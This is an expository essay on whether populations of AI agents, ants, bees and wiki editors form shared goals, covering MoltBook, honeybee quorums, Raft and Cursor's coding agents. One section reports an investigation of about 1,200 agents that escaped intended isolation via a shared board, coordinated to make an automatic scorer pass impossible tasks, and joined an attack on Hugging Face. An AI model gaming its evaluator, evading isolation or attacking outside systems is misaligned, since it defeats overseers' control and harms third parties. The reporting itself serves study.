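Riedl says that the results come from a single task and mostly from pairs of agents, and does not claim that a team does better than one agent. A single agent could find the number by halving the range at each guess. The experiment also provides only indirect evidence on the second test. Riedl treats the predictability of the group's error as a sign of stability, but a direct test would be to change the target or replace an agent halfway through and check whether the group recovers. Because the rules gave every agent the group's aim, the experiment cannot show whether a population would form an aim by itself.

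### Two million agents without a common aim

MoltBook, the social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and gave its members no common aim. Agents write posts, comment on them and vote. Far fewer agents took part than registered. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports about 2.6 million registrations, but its data up to 8 February contain only 38,830 agents that wrote a post. The two busiest commenters wrote about 18 per cent of all comments. People set up the agents and could give them instructions, so they played a larger part than the description "agents only" suggests. In February 2026 the security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people owned 1.5 million of the registered agents, and that the platform could not verify whether a post came from an AI model or a person. The studies of MoltBook nevertheless treat all participants as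 AI agents.

Li, Li and Zhou looked for signs that the agents influenced one another and found almost none. They compared the earlier and later posts of agents that had written at least ten. The content had changed only modestly, and least for the most active agents. It had not moved towards the platform's average. Agents did not write more posts like those that had received many votes. After an agent commented on a post, its own posts became no more similar to that post than to a random post from the same day.

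No agent stayed influential either, as the most influential agents changed from day to day. To test whether the population had a shared social memory, the researchers published 45 posts asking others to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations, and those were inconsistent.

The average content of the posts became very stable after the first few days, but this does not indicate a goal, because an average of tens of thousands of unrelated posts will hardly change from one day to the next. The data also cover less than two weeks, which is little time for norms to develop. However, agents did quickly take up a way of creating digital tokens and wrote thousands of posts about it. The researchers see this as evidence that agents coordinate quickly when there is something to gain, but the agents could also have been following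 their owners' instructions.

The scores on the three tiers of *Superminds Test*, for which Li and colleagues planted tasks on the platform, show how little the agents worked together even when somebody gave them a problem:

| Tier | Task | Posts without a reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | 2,158 very hard exam questions | 98.4% | The discussion reached the right answer on 0.14% of questions, compared with 7.0% for GPT-5.2 alone and 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone |
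| Combining information | 103 simple sums with the facts spread over several comments | 93 | 11 of 12 attempts were correct |
| Basic interaction | 50 posts asking agents to continue a count | 35 | 6 of 17 replies were correct |

The large gap in the first row comes mostly from questions that received no comments. On the 35 exam questions that did receive comments, the discussion got three right (8.6 per cent), while the two models alone got five (14.3 per cent) and seven (20.0 per cent). These results are too close to support a firm conclusion. When nine other models read the comments with explicit answers removed, three answered more questions correctly and five answered fewer.

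The silence may not be typical of the platform. In Li, Li and Zhou's data, 81 per cent of posts had at least one comment. Either agents were less interested in the planted posts than in others, or the platform had become quieter by the time of the test.

But agents that comment on posts are not necessarily responding to them. *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) analysed 3.5 million comments from the platform's first three weeks. About 65 per cent shared no more words with the post they appeared under than with random posts. A comparison of meanings confirmed that most of these comments were generic, though some may have discussed the post's subject in different words. Only 5 per cent of all comments replied to another comment, and one agent commented 1,002 times on a single post.

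The share of new words also fell as comments accumulated, to about a third by the fifteenth comment on a post. This figure is hard to interpret without a comparison to human discussions, where later comments also repeat words. A language model classed 28 per cent of 2,000 comments as spam and 22 per cent as off topic, but the sample was chosen to include many generic comments.

MoltBook therefore fails the first test for a group goal. Each agent's own model and instructions seem to predict its posts about as well as any fact about the population does. The second test does not apply, because the agents had no common course of action for a disturbance to interrupt. Shekkizhar and Earle note that the agents had no shared objective and that a population with a task might behave very differently.

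### The agents that organised themselves

A much smaller population had behaved very differently in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 came to use a shared message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how these agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

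Many of the agents had tasks impossible to solve as instructed, and wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They divided the work, though each could have pursued this goal alone. One agent became a central coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients passed parts of their assignments on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. During the attack, agents specialised in "lanes", and several of them gave the others their assignments.

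Most of the messages, however, were not used to assign work. The investigators classed about 3,800 as coordination, compared with roughly 37,000 as sharing information or ideas and 19,000 as questions or requests. Nearly 25,000 were addressed to particular agents.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An item could have an "owner", and others could announce a HOLD to ask everyone to wait, or a VETO to forbid an action. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared, and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate announced a countdown, received no veto and replaced the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and left the replacement in place.

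These rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD, the same kind of conflict that arises when two planners edit one file. An agent also posted under another's name by mistake, which set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, though at least one acted on a signature without checking it.

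Agents also duplicated work. The central coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and two agents separately invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other. The first mailbox never received a message, but the second became a model for others.

The agents' separate aims explain much of what this population did, because an agent with an impossible task could gain by exchanging information with others that had the same problem. But those aims do not explain why some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. The group's aim predicts this behaviour better, since the volunteers could expect the results to help only the other agents.

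The evidence is weaker than it first appears. Many volunteers had little of their budget left or believed they could no longer pass, so they may have felt they were giving up little. But at least one agent with a large remaining budget agreed to stop early after others pressed it. Another decided an experiment was too risky for its own task and withdrew.

The group also recovered from some disturbances. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another with a larger budget, which continued the work. Hundreds of agents switched projects within hours when a different one looked more promising for the same purpose. A team kept going after losing its owner. But early on 12 July a large fraction of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and activity fell sharply. The group may have depended on its coordinators, but it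 is equally possible that too few agents remained, or that they had lost interest because the attack had not helped with the scorer.

The case also counts against a strict reading of the fourth premise. The agents pursued a common aim for days while overwriting and repeating each other's work and ignoring holds. A group apparently needs to reconcile only enough of the states its joint actions depend on, rather than all its states. The conflicts still wasted effort, and nobody can say how much more the agents would have achieved without them.

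Wijk and colleagues had six days to analyse an enormous amount of text and relied heavily on AI agents to read it. They warn that these readers made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was. The message counts are probably more reliable than the interpretation of why the agents being studied acted as they did.

### Why size does not explain the difference

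The smaller population came closer to having a goal of its own. Counting only active agents narrows the size gap, but MoltBook still had about 19 times as many commenting agents as the July board had participants.

| | MoltBook | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Over two million registered, about 23,000 commenting in the first three weeks | About 1,200 on the board |
| Common task | None | The same set of tasks, and often the same obstacle |
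| Models | Various | About 95% one internal model, the rest GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Means of communication | Public posts and comments | A message board |
| Training to collaborate | Unknown | Possible |
| Group goal | No sign of one | Partly passes both tests |

This comparison shows that having many agents is not enough for a group to form a goal of its own, and that at this scale the number of agents is not the deciding factor. A place to exchange messages is not enough either, since both populations had one. The populations differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that small groups are better at forming goals.

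A shared task is the most obvious explanation. Agents on the July board had good reason to read each other's posts because they were working on the same kind of problem, while an agent on MoltBook could ignore everyone else without losing anything. But almost all the July agents also ran on one model. Copies of a model tend to reason alike, which may have helped them understand each other's terse messages and accept the same rules. The investigators describe this internal model as highly persistent, so it may have kept going where the agents on MoltBook would have stopped.

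Training may also explain why the agents accepted assignments so readily. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with others in certain cases. OpenAI says it keeps agents isolated in most of its training and evaluation, but that some samples let a model delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate. The investigators did not examine whether this training caused the behaviour, because the question was outside their agreed scope.

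Riedl's experiment suggests that sharing a task and a model is not always enough to coordinate a group. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 with the same task showed little coordinated alignment until the prompt told them to think about the others. But those agents could not exchange messages, so the result may not apply to agents that can.

The two populations are also hard to compare because researchers counted them differently. The 1,200 agents are those that used the board, out of tens of thousands running, while MoltBook's two million include everyone who registered. A fairer comparison would count only the MoltBook agents that regularly replied to others.

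Researchers could separate some of these explanations by giving several hundred agents a message board and changing one feature at a time: whether the agents have the same task, whether they run on the same model, and whether that model was trained to collaborate. If agents with unrelated tasks still organised themselves, the common task could not be the main cause. If only agents trained to collaborate organised themselves, the ability to form a common goal would depend mainly on what agents had learned before they met.

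## Shared records as memory outside the agents

A group whose members remember little can still act coherently if it has a shared record, stored outside the agents, that they can all read and change. A shared record can also make coordination easier, since a hundred members need only a hundred links if each checks the record, instead of 4,950 to connect every pair. But MoltBook's agents had a shared record and formed no common aim, so much depends on the kind of record and how members use it.

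### Traces that prompt the next action

Stigmergy is coordination through traces that agents leave in their surroundings. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959, from the Greek for "mark" and "work", to explain how termites build without a plan or a supervisor. A termite that comes across a half-built pillar adds to it, and the new shape prompts the same termite or another to act next. In a 1997 review of self-organisation in insects, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues contrast this with following a recipe, where instructions fix the sequence of steps in advance.

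*Macrotermes* termites build with soil pellets that carry a scent. At first they drop the pellets at random. Once a heap reaches a certain size, its scent attracts more termites, who add more pellets. But the scent fades, and if there are too few builders it disappears between trips, so the pellets stay scattered. With enough builders, the heaps grow into pillars, although each termite behaves just as it would in a smaller group.

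Termite building is a real exception to the idea that numbers alone achieve nothing, because only the number of termites determines whether they scatter pellets or build a pillar. But the termites already had a record, the scent in the pellets, and an inherited response to it. Without the scent, more termites would presumably just scatter more pellets.

### Two branches of a bridge

The best-known experiments on stigmergy put a bridge with two branches between an ant nest and some food. Ants leave a scent called a pheromone as they walk and tend to follow the stronger trail. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues found a rule that fits the choices of Argentine ants. If $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of ants that have already used each branch, the next ant takes branch A with probability

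$$P_A=\frac{(20+A)^2}{(20+A)^2+(20+B)^2}.$$

Adding 20 to each branch's count keeps choices nearly random while the trails are weak, and squaring the totals makes ants favour the stronger trail more than in proportion to its total. If ten ants have used A and five have used B, the probability that the next ant takes A is $30^2/(30^2+25^2)$, or 0.59.

Branch A has had two thirds of the traffic so far, but the next ant has only a 59 per cent chance of choosing it, so A's lead tends to shrink. After 60 crossings of A and 40 of B, that chance is 64 per cent, which is more than A's 60 per cent share of the traffic, so its lead tends to grow. The shift from shrinking to growing leads comes at about 40 crossings in total. From then on, the ants increasingly concentrate on one branch, and if the two are equally long, chance decides which.

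A shorter branch has an advantage because the ants that take it return sooner. Suppose the short branch takes one minute to cross and the long one takes two, and ten ants set out on each.

1. After one minute, the ten ants on the short branch reach the food. At that end of the bridge the short branch has ten marks and the long one none, because the other ants are still on their way. Each returning ant therefore takes the short branch with probability $30^2/(30^2+20^2)=0.69$, so about seven of the ten do.
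2. A minute later, those seven reach the nest. At that end the short branch now has 17 marks and the long one 10, so the next ants to leave take the short branch 60 per cent of the time.

The colony can find the shorter route this way without any ant comparing the two. *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989) demonstrated this with a bridge that had one branch twice as long as the other.

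### When the trail lasts too long

The same ants failed to switch to the short branch when researchers added it half an hour after the long one. Bonabeau and colleagues explain that the long branch was by then too strongly marked. According to the choice rule, after 1,000 crossings of the long branch, an ant takes an unmarked alternative only about once in 2,600 times, and all the other ants strengthen the old trail.

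Evaporation can free a colony from an old trail, because it removes marks that no ant renews. With steady traffic, the number of marks present at any time is the number of crossings per minute multiplied by the minutes an average mark lasts. For two equally long branches, the traffic settles where each branch's share of new marks equals its share of existing ones, which requires

$$\frac{A}{B}=\left(\frac{20+A}{20+B}\right)^2.$$

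An even split always satisfies this equation. An uneven one does so only if $A\times B=400$, which is possible only with more than 40 marks in total. Above that number the even split is unstable, and the colony ends up with an uneven one:

| Marks present at any time | Ants on the busier branch | Ants on the other branch |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or fewer | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 80% | 20% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% |
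| 1,000 | 99.96% | 0.04% |

At ten crossings a minute, ants never form a common trail if their marks last four minutes or less. If the marks last ten minutes, a clear trail forms, but 4 per cent of the ants still take the other branch and can start a better trail there if that branch is shorter. If the marks last 100 minutes, hardly any ants try the other branch. In the experiment, the pheromone lasted about as long as a trial, so it evaporated too slowly.

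A larger colony that makes four times as many crossings a minute can keep a trail just as strong with marks that last a quarter as long, so it can abandon a bad route four times as fast. Bonabeau and colleagues suggest that how quickly trail scents evaporate may have evolved together with colony size for this reason.

Black garden ants (*Lasius niger*) rely less on the trail alone. An ant halfway along the long branch often notices that it is walking almost at right angles to its intended direction and turns back. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) compared mathematical models with experiments and found that these U-turns contributed much more to the choice of the shorter path than trail-laying in both directions did. A little private memory thus lets ants correct a shared trail that would otherwise mislead them.

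### The direction of a moving load

Ants can also coordinate through something shorter-lived than a trail. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) tested ants and people on the same puzzle in different sizes. They had to move a large T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The load fits through only after an indirect sequence of turns, and the most obvious first move is wrong.

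The ants, which took the load for food and tried to bring it home, worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80. According to Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, very few single ants ever solved the puzzle, the small groups solved it about half the time, and the large groups always did if they had enough tries. The large groups therefore did far better than their average member. The comparison does not show whether they did better than the best of 80 ants working separately, which would be a harder test.

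In Dreyer and colleagues' model, an ant that grabs the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds and then mostly goes along with the load's movement. In a small group, each new arrival can change the direction, so the load wanders and gets stuck in dead ends. In a large group, one ant makes little difference, so the load keeps its direction, slides along a wall and often reaches an opening. The researchers call this persistence a short-term memory, which the group holds in the alignment of its pulls, so no single ant has to remember which way the load was going.

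The load's movement is much like a shared record, since every ant can feel it and change it, but it lasts only while the ants keep pulling. Larger groups hold their direction better because all the ants are attached to one object. According to *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size*, the ants' influence on one another grows in proportion to their number. In the magnet model, adding ants raises $J$ until the group crosses the threshold and moves as one. These groups could still respond to outside information, since a robot pulling with the force of two or three ants could reverse the load's direction.

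People worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in a group of 26. Weizmann Institute of Science's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) describes how some groups had to communicate roughly as the ants did. They could not speak or gesture, wore masks and sunglasses, and held the load only by handles that measured each person's pull. In these groups the load's movement made people's results worse. Giancotti gives the following approximate shares that solved the puzzle in fewer than 13 attempts:

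| People | Solved in fewer than 13 attempts |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 60% |
| In groups that could not talk | 17% |
| In groups that could talk | 75% |

When people could not talk, the majority of the first few to pull in effect set the direction, and the others quickly went along. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people backed the move they expected others to choose, which was usually the obvious one. People standing around a large load may also have seen less of the maze than someone working alone. Either way, the groups lost the ability to plan several moves ahead, which a person working alone had and the ants never did.

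Groups that could talk spent tens of seconds discussing a move before making it. They did slightly better than individuals on this measure, but *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, the researchers' summary from the Weizmann Institute of Science, describes their performance as close to their average member's and no better than their best member's. People still did better than ants on average, and the experiment used only one puzzle. Even so, it shows that a signal that lets simple agents persist in a direction may be too crude for agents with their own plans.

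### A novel that anyone could rewrite

People usually coordinate through text, which can hold whole plans but takes much longer to read than a trail. On 1 February 2007, Penguin Books and De Montfort University opened *A Million Penguins*, a wiki (a website whose visitors can edit its pages) for the public to write a novel together. Within three weeks it received about 9,000 edits and 250,000 page views, according to De Montfort University's *A Million Penguins (analysis)*. In all, 662 people contributed, but no coherent plot developed.

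The edits averaged about one every 3.4 minutes. Someone who spent three hours reading the text would have missed more than 50 changes and could easily have added a scene that no longer fitted. Participants complained about the pace. *a million penguins* (Institute for the Future of the Book, 2007) reports that Penguin tried freezing the wiki for several hours each afternoon so that people could read a stable version.

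Vandalism was also a problem, though a team of students moderated the site. Vandalism alone had ended an earlier wiki, which the *Los Angeles Times* opened in 2005 so that readers could rewrite its editorials. The newspaper closed it after two days because it could not keep up with the vandals. Removing vandalism would not have been enough to save the novel's plot, because writers can contradict each other while writing good chapters in good faith. One might kill the detective in chapter two while another has the detective make an arrest in chapter nine.

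The novel's contributors also had no standard for deciding which edits to keep. In the De Montfort report, Bruce Mason and Sue Thomas discuss whether one prolific contributor, YellowBanana, was a vandal, a genius or a troll. On a wiki with no agreed plot or style, the same edits could fit all three descriptions. Mason and Thomas did not consider the project a failure. They call the result "rude, chaotic, grotesque, sporadically brilliant" and value it as a unique cultural text, in a passage quoted by the Institute for the Future of the Book. It worked as a carnival, where the parts don't have to fit together, but not as a novel.

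### How Wikipedia keeps most pages consistent

Wikipedia uses the same kind of software and is much larger. Its English edition has more than seven million articles and receives about two edits a second, or around 170,000 a day. Spread evenly, that would be one edit per article about every 40 days. Popular and disputed articles change much faster, but most can stay the same long enough for people to read them. An editor correcting one article also rarely needs to know what has just changed in an unrelated one.

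This separation prevents many conflicts, and rules handle many of those that remain. Wikipedia editors should support their claims with published sources and describe disputes neutrally, so two people who disagree about a date can check a source. The site keeps every earlier version of a page, and anyone can restore one in a few seconds. An editor who reverts the same page more than three times within 24 hours risks a block, which stops two opponents from undoing each other's edits forever. Administrators can also lock a page until its editors reach agreement.

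In a 2004 paper on cooperation and conflict in Wikipedia, Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and Kushal Dave reported that when someone deleted most of a page, the median time until another person restored it was under three minutes. Repair is quick partly because restoring a page takes about the same effort as deleting it, while a plot hole in a novel can take far longer to fix than to create.

Maintaining this consistency takes a good deal of coordination on Wikipedia. Aniket Kittur and colleagues found in *He Says, She Says* (2007) that the share of edits made to articles fell from over 90 per cent in 2001 to about 70 per cent in 2006. The rest went to discussions, policies and other pages around the articles. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds in Wikipedia* (2008), Kittur and Robert Kraut found that adding editors improved an article only when the editors coordinated in a suitable way,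 and otherwise made it worse. When an article had many editors, it helped if a few of them did most of the work and gave it a structure. Discussion between editors did not have the same benefit in large groups.

An error on a page that few people check can last for years. In 2007 someone wrote a Wikipedia article about the "Bicholim conflict", a war in India that never took place. The article was long, coherent and apparently well sourced, and volunteers gave it a quality award. It was deleted only at the end of 2012, after an editor looked for the sources and found that they did not exist. Readers had relied on a record that looked well established, as the ants on the long branch did.

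The two wikis differ in more than their rules. The novel was open for weeks and attracted many people who wanted to play, while Wikipedia has developed its procedures over more than twenty years. An encyclopedia is also much easier to divide than a story. The comparison shows that access to a common text is not enough, but given these differences, it cannot show that Wikipedia's rules would have saved the novel.

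### What a useful record has to do

Four properties of the record explain most of the differences between these cases. It has to persist, reach the members who need it, drop stale entries, and offer a way to settle conflicts.

| Record | Does it persist? | Does it reach those who need it? | Does it drop stale entries? | How does it settle conflicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine ants' trail | While ants renew it | Yes, where they choose a branch | Too slowly in the experiment | Ants favour the stronger trail |
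| The ants' moving load | While they keep pulling | Yes, through each ant's grip | Quickly, when the direction changes | The stronger combined pull wins |
| *A Million Penguins* | Often only until the next edit | Poorly, because it changed too fast to read | Only if a writer noticed them | No agreed standard |
| Wikipedia | Yes, with all earlier versions | Mostly, one article at a time | Only if an editor notices them | Sources, reversions and rules |

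Evaporation weakens all scent trails, so faster evaporation clears bad routes sooner but also makes good ones harder to keep. A written record can avoid this trade-off if outdated entries are marked but kept in the history. Someone still has to notice that an entry is outdated, which becomes harder as the record grows.

Getting information to the right members also becomes harder as a group grows, unless the shared record condenses what members contribute. An ant at a fork senses the strength of two trails, whether ten ants or ten thousand laid them. A message board grows longer with every post, so its readers need an index or a summary. The forums of the largest agent teams listed only some of the posts.

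The workshop planners' six-line plan was also a shared record, but the planner who booked the hall did not learn that the date had changed. Wikipedia editors can put pages on a watchlist that shows recent changes. If the planners' file had alerted everyone whose task depended on the date, that planner could have booked the hall for Friday without rereading the whole plan.

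## Quorums, division of work and common interest

Even with a good shared record, a group needs a way to tell when a question is settled. Telling the workshop planners about a new date, for example, helps only after somebody has chosen one. The group also needs to divide the work so that one change does not disrupt everything else, and its members need a reason to serve the group.

### How a honeybee swarm chooses a home

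In spring, a honeybee queen leaves the hive with about half the workers, and the swarm settles on a nearby branch until it has chosen a new home. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*, most of the bees never visit a possible site, and most of those that do visit only one. Hardly any bee compares two sites, but the swarm still usually finds the best one.

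1. **Scouting:** Several hundred bees search the area, and perhaps a dozen find a suitable cavity.
2. **Dancing:** A successful scout returns and performs a waggle dance that tells other scouts where the site is. Better sites get longer dances and so attract more scouts, who inspect the site themselves before dancing for it. Martin Lindauer discovered this use of the dance when he noticed dancers on a swarm that carried no nectar or pollen, as Seeley, Visscher and Passino recount in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*.
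3. **Fading:** A scout dances less after each trip to her site and eventually stops. Thomas Seeley measured a drop of about 15 dance circuits per trip. A scout that starts with 90 circuits therefore performs 315 in all, and one that starts with 45 performs only 90, so fading turns a twofold difference into a 3.5-fold one.
4. **Stop signals:** A scout may butt her head against a dancer while vibrating briefly. After several such signals, the dancer stops.
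5. **Quorum:** Once some 10 to 20 scouts are at one site together, scouts begin to make a piping sound on the swarm. The other bees warm up their flight muscles, and the swarm takes off an hour or so later.

Honeybee scouts mostly aim stop signals at scouts from rival sites. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, gave two swarms a choice of two identical nest boxes and marked each box's visitors with a different colour of paint. While a swarm was deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other box and only 24 from scouts of their own. After the decision, dancers of both colours received stop signals about equally often, which probably helped gather all the scouts for the flight.

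A model of this process explains why the signals are useful. Suppose two sites have the same value $v$. Scouts recruit uncommitted bees at a rate of $v$ and lose interest at a rate of $1/v$. Stop signals make scouts on both sides uncommitted again at the same rate, because each side can signal the other, so they do not change one side's lead directly. But they enlarge the uncommitted share $u$, from which the larger side recruits more. A small lead $d$ changes at the rate

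$$\left(vu-\frac1v\right)d,$$

so it grows only if $u$ is above $1/v^2$. With too few stop signals, too few scouts are uncommitted and the swarm stays evenly split. The strength of signalling needed to break the deadlock is

$$\sigma^*=\frac{4v^3}{(v^2-1)^2},$$

which is 3.6 for sites of value 2 but only 1.7 for sites of value 3. With signals of strength 2, a swarm would choose at random between the two better sites but remain undecided between the two worse ones. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, point out that indecision can be useful here, because the uncommitted scouts may still find a third, better site. They suggest that a swarm running out of food could signal more strongly and settle for a poor site, but they showed this only in simulations.

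### Acting before everyone agrees

A swarm can choose a home before its dancers agree. In *Choosing a home*, Seeley and Visscher (2003) watched four swarms and found that piping began when at least 10 to 15 scouts had gathered at one box, sometimes while the dancers were still evenly divided. Piping did not start when all the dancers favoured one box but few scouts were there. To test this, they later placed five boxes close together, which spread the scouts out, and piping and take-off came much later than with a single box.

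Waiting for all dancers to agree would probably be more accurate, but one stubborn dancer could keep thousands of bees on an exposed branch while they use up their food. A larger quorum takes longer to form but makes it less likely that a few mistaken scouts will commit the swarm to a poor site. The quorum size can also stay the same as the swarm grows, whereas checking that all dancers agree takes more effort in a larger swarm.

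But two sites can reach the quorum at once. In one of the four swarms, both boxes had many visitors when the bees took off. The swarm split around a building, and one part flew about 40 metres before it stopped. The bees gathered again and moved successfully about an hour later. Seeley and Visscher knew of three swarms that had taken off while strongly divided between two sites. All three split in the air, and one lost its queen.

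### Why two majorities must overlap

Computer systems can rule out this kind of split by using a majority as the quorum. In a group of five, a majority is at least three members, and any two majorities share at least one member because three plus three is more than five. If each member votes only once on a question, two conflicting decisions cannot both get a majority. In general, two quorums of $q$ members in a group of $n$ share at least $2q-n$ members.

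| Members | Quorum | Members that two quorums must share | Members that can stop without preventing a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 101 | 51 | 1 | 50 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 300 scouts | 15 | 0 | 285 |

Any two quorums need to share only one member if everybody follows the rules. If one member might vote yes to some colleagues and no to others, they have to share at least two, so that at least one shared member is honest. A group of four with a quorum of three meets this condition.

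The same overlap keeps a shared record up to date. If every change must reach a majority of the copies and every reader consults a majority, at least one of the copies consulted contains the latest change. The reader can identify it by its version number.

Adding members lets a group survive more failures but does not help the group decide faster, since a group of 101 needs 51 votes where a group of five needs three. It can also make conflicting decisions possible. Suppose D and E join A, B and C, but A and B are still using the old member list. A and B then count as a majority of the old three, while C, D and E are a majority of the new five, and the two majorities have no member in common. Raft, a widely used protocol, can avoid this by requiring majorities of both the old and the new group during the change.

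Members also have to remember their votes. A member that crashes, forgets its vote and votes again can give both sides a majority. And a majority can still choose badly, because the overlap between majorities only prevents the group from making two different decisions.

### How many connections a system can bear

After members make a decision, they have to carry it out without constantly disturbing one another. In *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972), Robert May asked when disturbances die out in an ecosystem. Many ecologists had assumed that ecosystems with more species and connections were more stable.

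May's model has $S$ species, each of which would return to its normal numbers at a rate of 1 if left alone. Each species affects any other with probability $C$. These effects are random, average zero and have a typical size of $s$. A large system of this kind is almost certainly stable if

$$s\sqrt{SC}<1,$$

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is above 1. Each species receives about $SC$ effects from others. Because they are random and partly cancel out, their combined size grows with the square root of their number. The system becomes unstable when they outweigh each species' own tendency to recover.

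With $s=0.2$ and $C=0.25$, the limit is 100 species, each affected by about 25 others. A system of 1,000 species could also be stable if $C$ were below 0.025, because each species would then be affected by fewer than 25 others. The model therefore limits the number of connections per member rather than the number of members.

May suggested that dividing a system into separate blocks could make it more stable. In *Modularity and stability in ecological communities* (2016), Grilli, Rogers and Allesina later showed that blocks with many internal connections and few external ones increase stability only moderately, and only under some conditions. The opposite arrangement, with most connections running between blocks, can greatly reduce stability.

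The criterion applies to a group of agents only by analogy. An agent that corrects its own work while others keep changing what it depends on is like one of May's species. But agents do not affect each other at random, and a stable group may still do poor work.

### Simon's two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon gave another reason to build in blocks. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches of 1,000 parts, with a 1 per cent chance of interruption each time they try to add a part. Tempus builds each watch in one piece, which falls apart if he is interrupted. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and then joins ten larger ones into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

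Tempus completes a watch only if he gets through 1,000 steps without an interruption, which has a probability of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. Hora needs 111 assemblies of ten steps each and completes an assembly at the first attempt 90 per cent of the time. The expected number of steps needed for $k$ successes in a row is

$$\frac{0.99^{-k}-1}{0.01}.$$

This gives about 2.3 million steps for Tempus and $111\times10.6$, or about 1,170, for Hora. Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000.

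Hora's method needs subassemblies that hold together on their own and fit the others later. The designer of a watch has already made sure of this. The workshop planners could also work on the hall, the lunches and the train tickets separately, but they would have to set the date first because all three depend on it.

### Hundreds of agents writing one program

The software company Cursor has tried several ways of dividing a programming project among agents. According to its own account, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), it began with agents of equal status that chose tasks from a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before claiming a task, so that no two agents took the same one. Some agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or crashed while holding it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three.

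Cursor then replaced the locks with a check that prevented lost updates. This was more reliable, but agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for the whole project.

The company made more progress after it separated planning from execution. Planners studied the code, created tasks and could hand parts of the planning to sub-planners. Each worker completed one task without coordinating with the others. After each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. Hundreds of workers spent nearly a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. But line count is a poor measure of quality, and Lin later wrote that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

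In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, published later in 2026, Lin compares the old system with an improved one. Each had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without seeing the original code or its tests. After four hours, the new system's versions passed between 73 and 85 per cent of a large test suite, while the old system's passed between 11 and 77 per cent. All of the new system's versions eventually passed every test.

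The clearest difference appeared in the runs with the model Grok 4.5:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Edit conflicts | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Main components of the program | 54, including three separate SQL packages | 9 |

In its first two hours, the old system saved about 70 times as many changes as the new one. Much of this activity was agents undoing or repeating each other's work.

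Both systems had planners and workers, so the comparison concerns how planners divide the work and does not show that a hierarchy is better than none. In the new system, planners must ensure that no two branches of the project decide the same question, and they record shared decisions in documents that the code refers to. When workers' edits conflict, a neutral agent merges them. Cursor had earlier removed a similar role because it caused delays and workers seemed able to resolve conflicts themselves. At the new system's pace, however, workers tended to overwrite each other's changes or give up their own.

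Lin suspects that the agents benefit more from using their limited memory well than from working at the same time. A planner does not fill its context window with details of the code, and a worker can use its whole context window for one small task. This is plausible, but the test cannot confirm it, because Cursor changed many things at once, reports only one old and one new run for each choice of models, and reports no test of a single agent given the same resources.

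Dividing the work did make it possible to use cheaper models. The workers cost $9,373 when GPT-5.5 did everything, but $411 when Opus 4.8 planned and the cheaper Composer 2.5 carried out the tasks. The quality was similar in both cases.

### When a manager helps

Managers do not always help. In the 12-hour optimisation tasks, teams that communicated only through a manager did worse than teams with a shared forum, although a coordinator had helped greatly with financial analysis. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026), a coordinator divided web programming among specialised agents. This system did about as well as other systems and used a similar number of tokens, but took longer.

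A hierarchy is most likely to help when a few early decisions affect many tasks that are otherwise mostly independent. A planner can then make these decisions once, and workers need little from one another afterwards. A hierarchy is likely to hurt when workers need one another's discoveries throughout, as in the 12-hour tasks. Cursor's system partly avoids this problem by letting planners share documents and workers read the same code.

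### How evolution suppresses conflict

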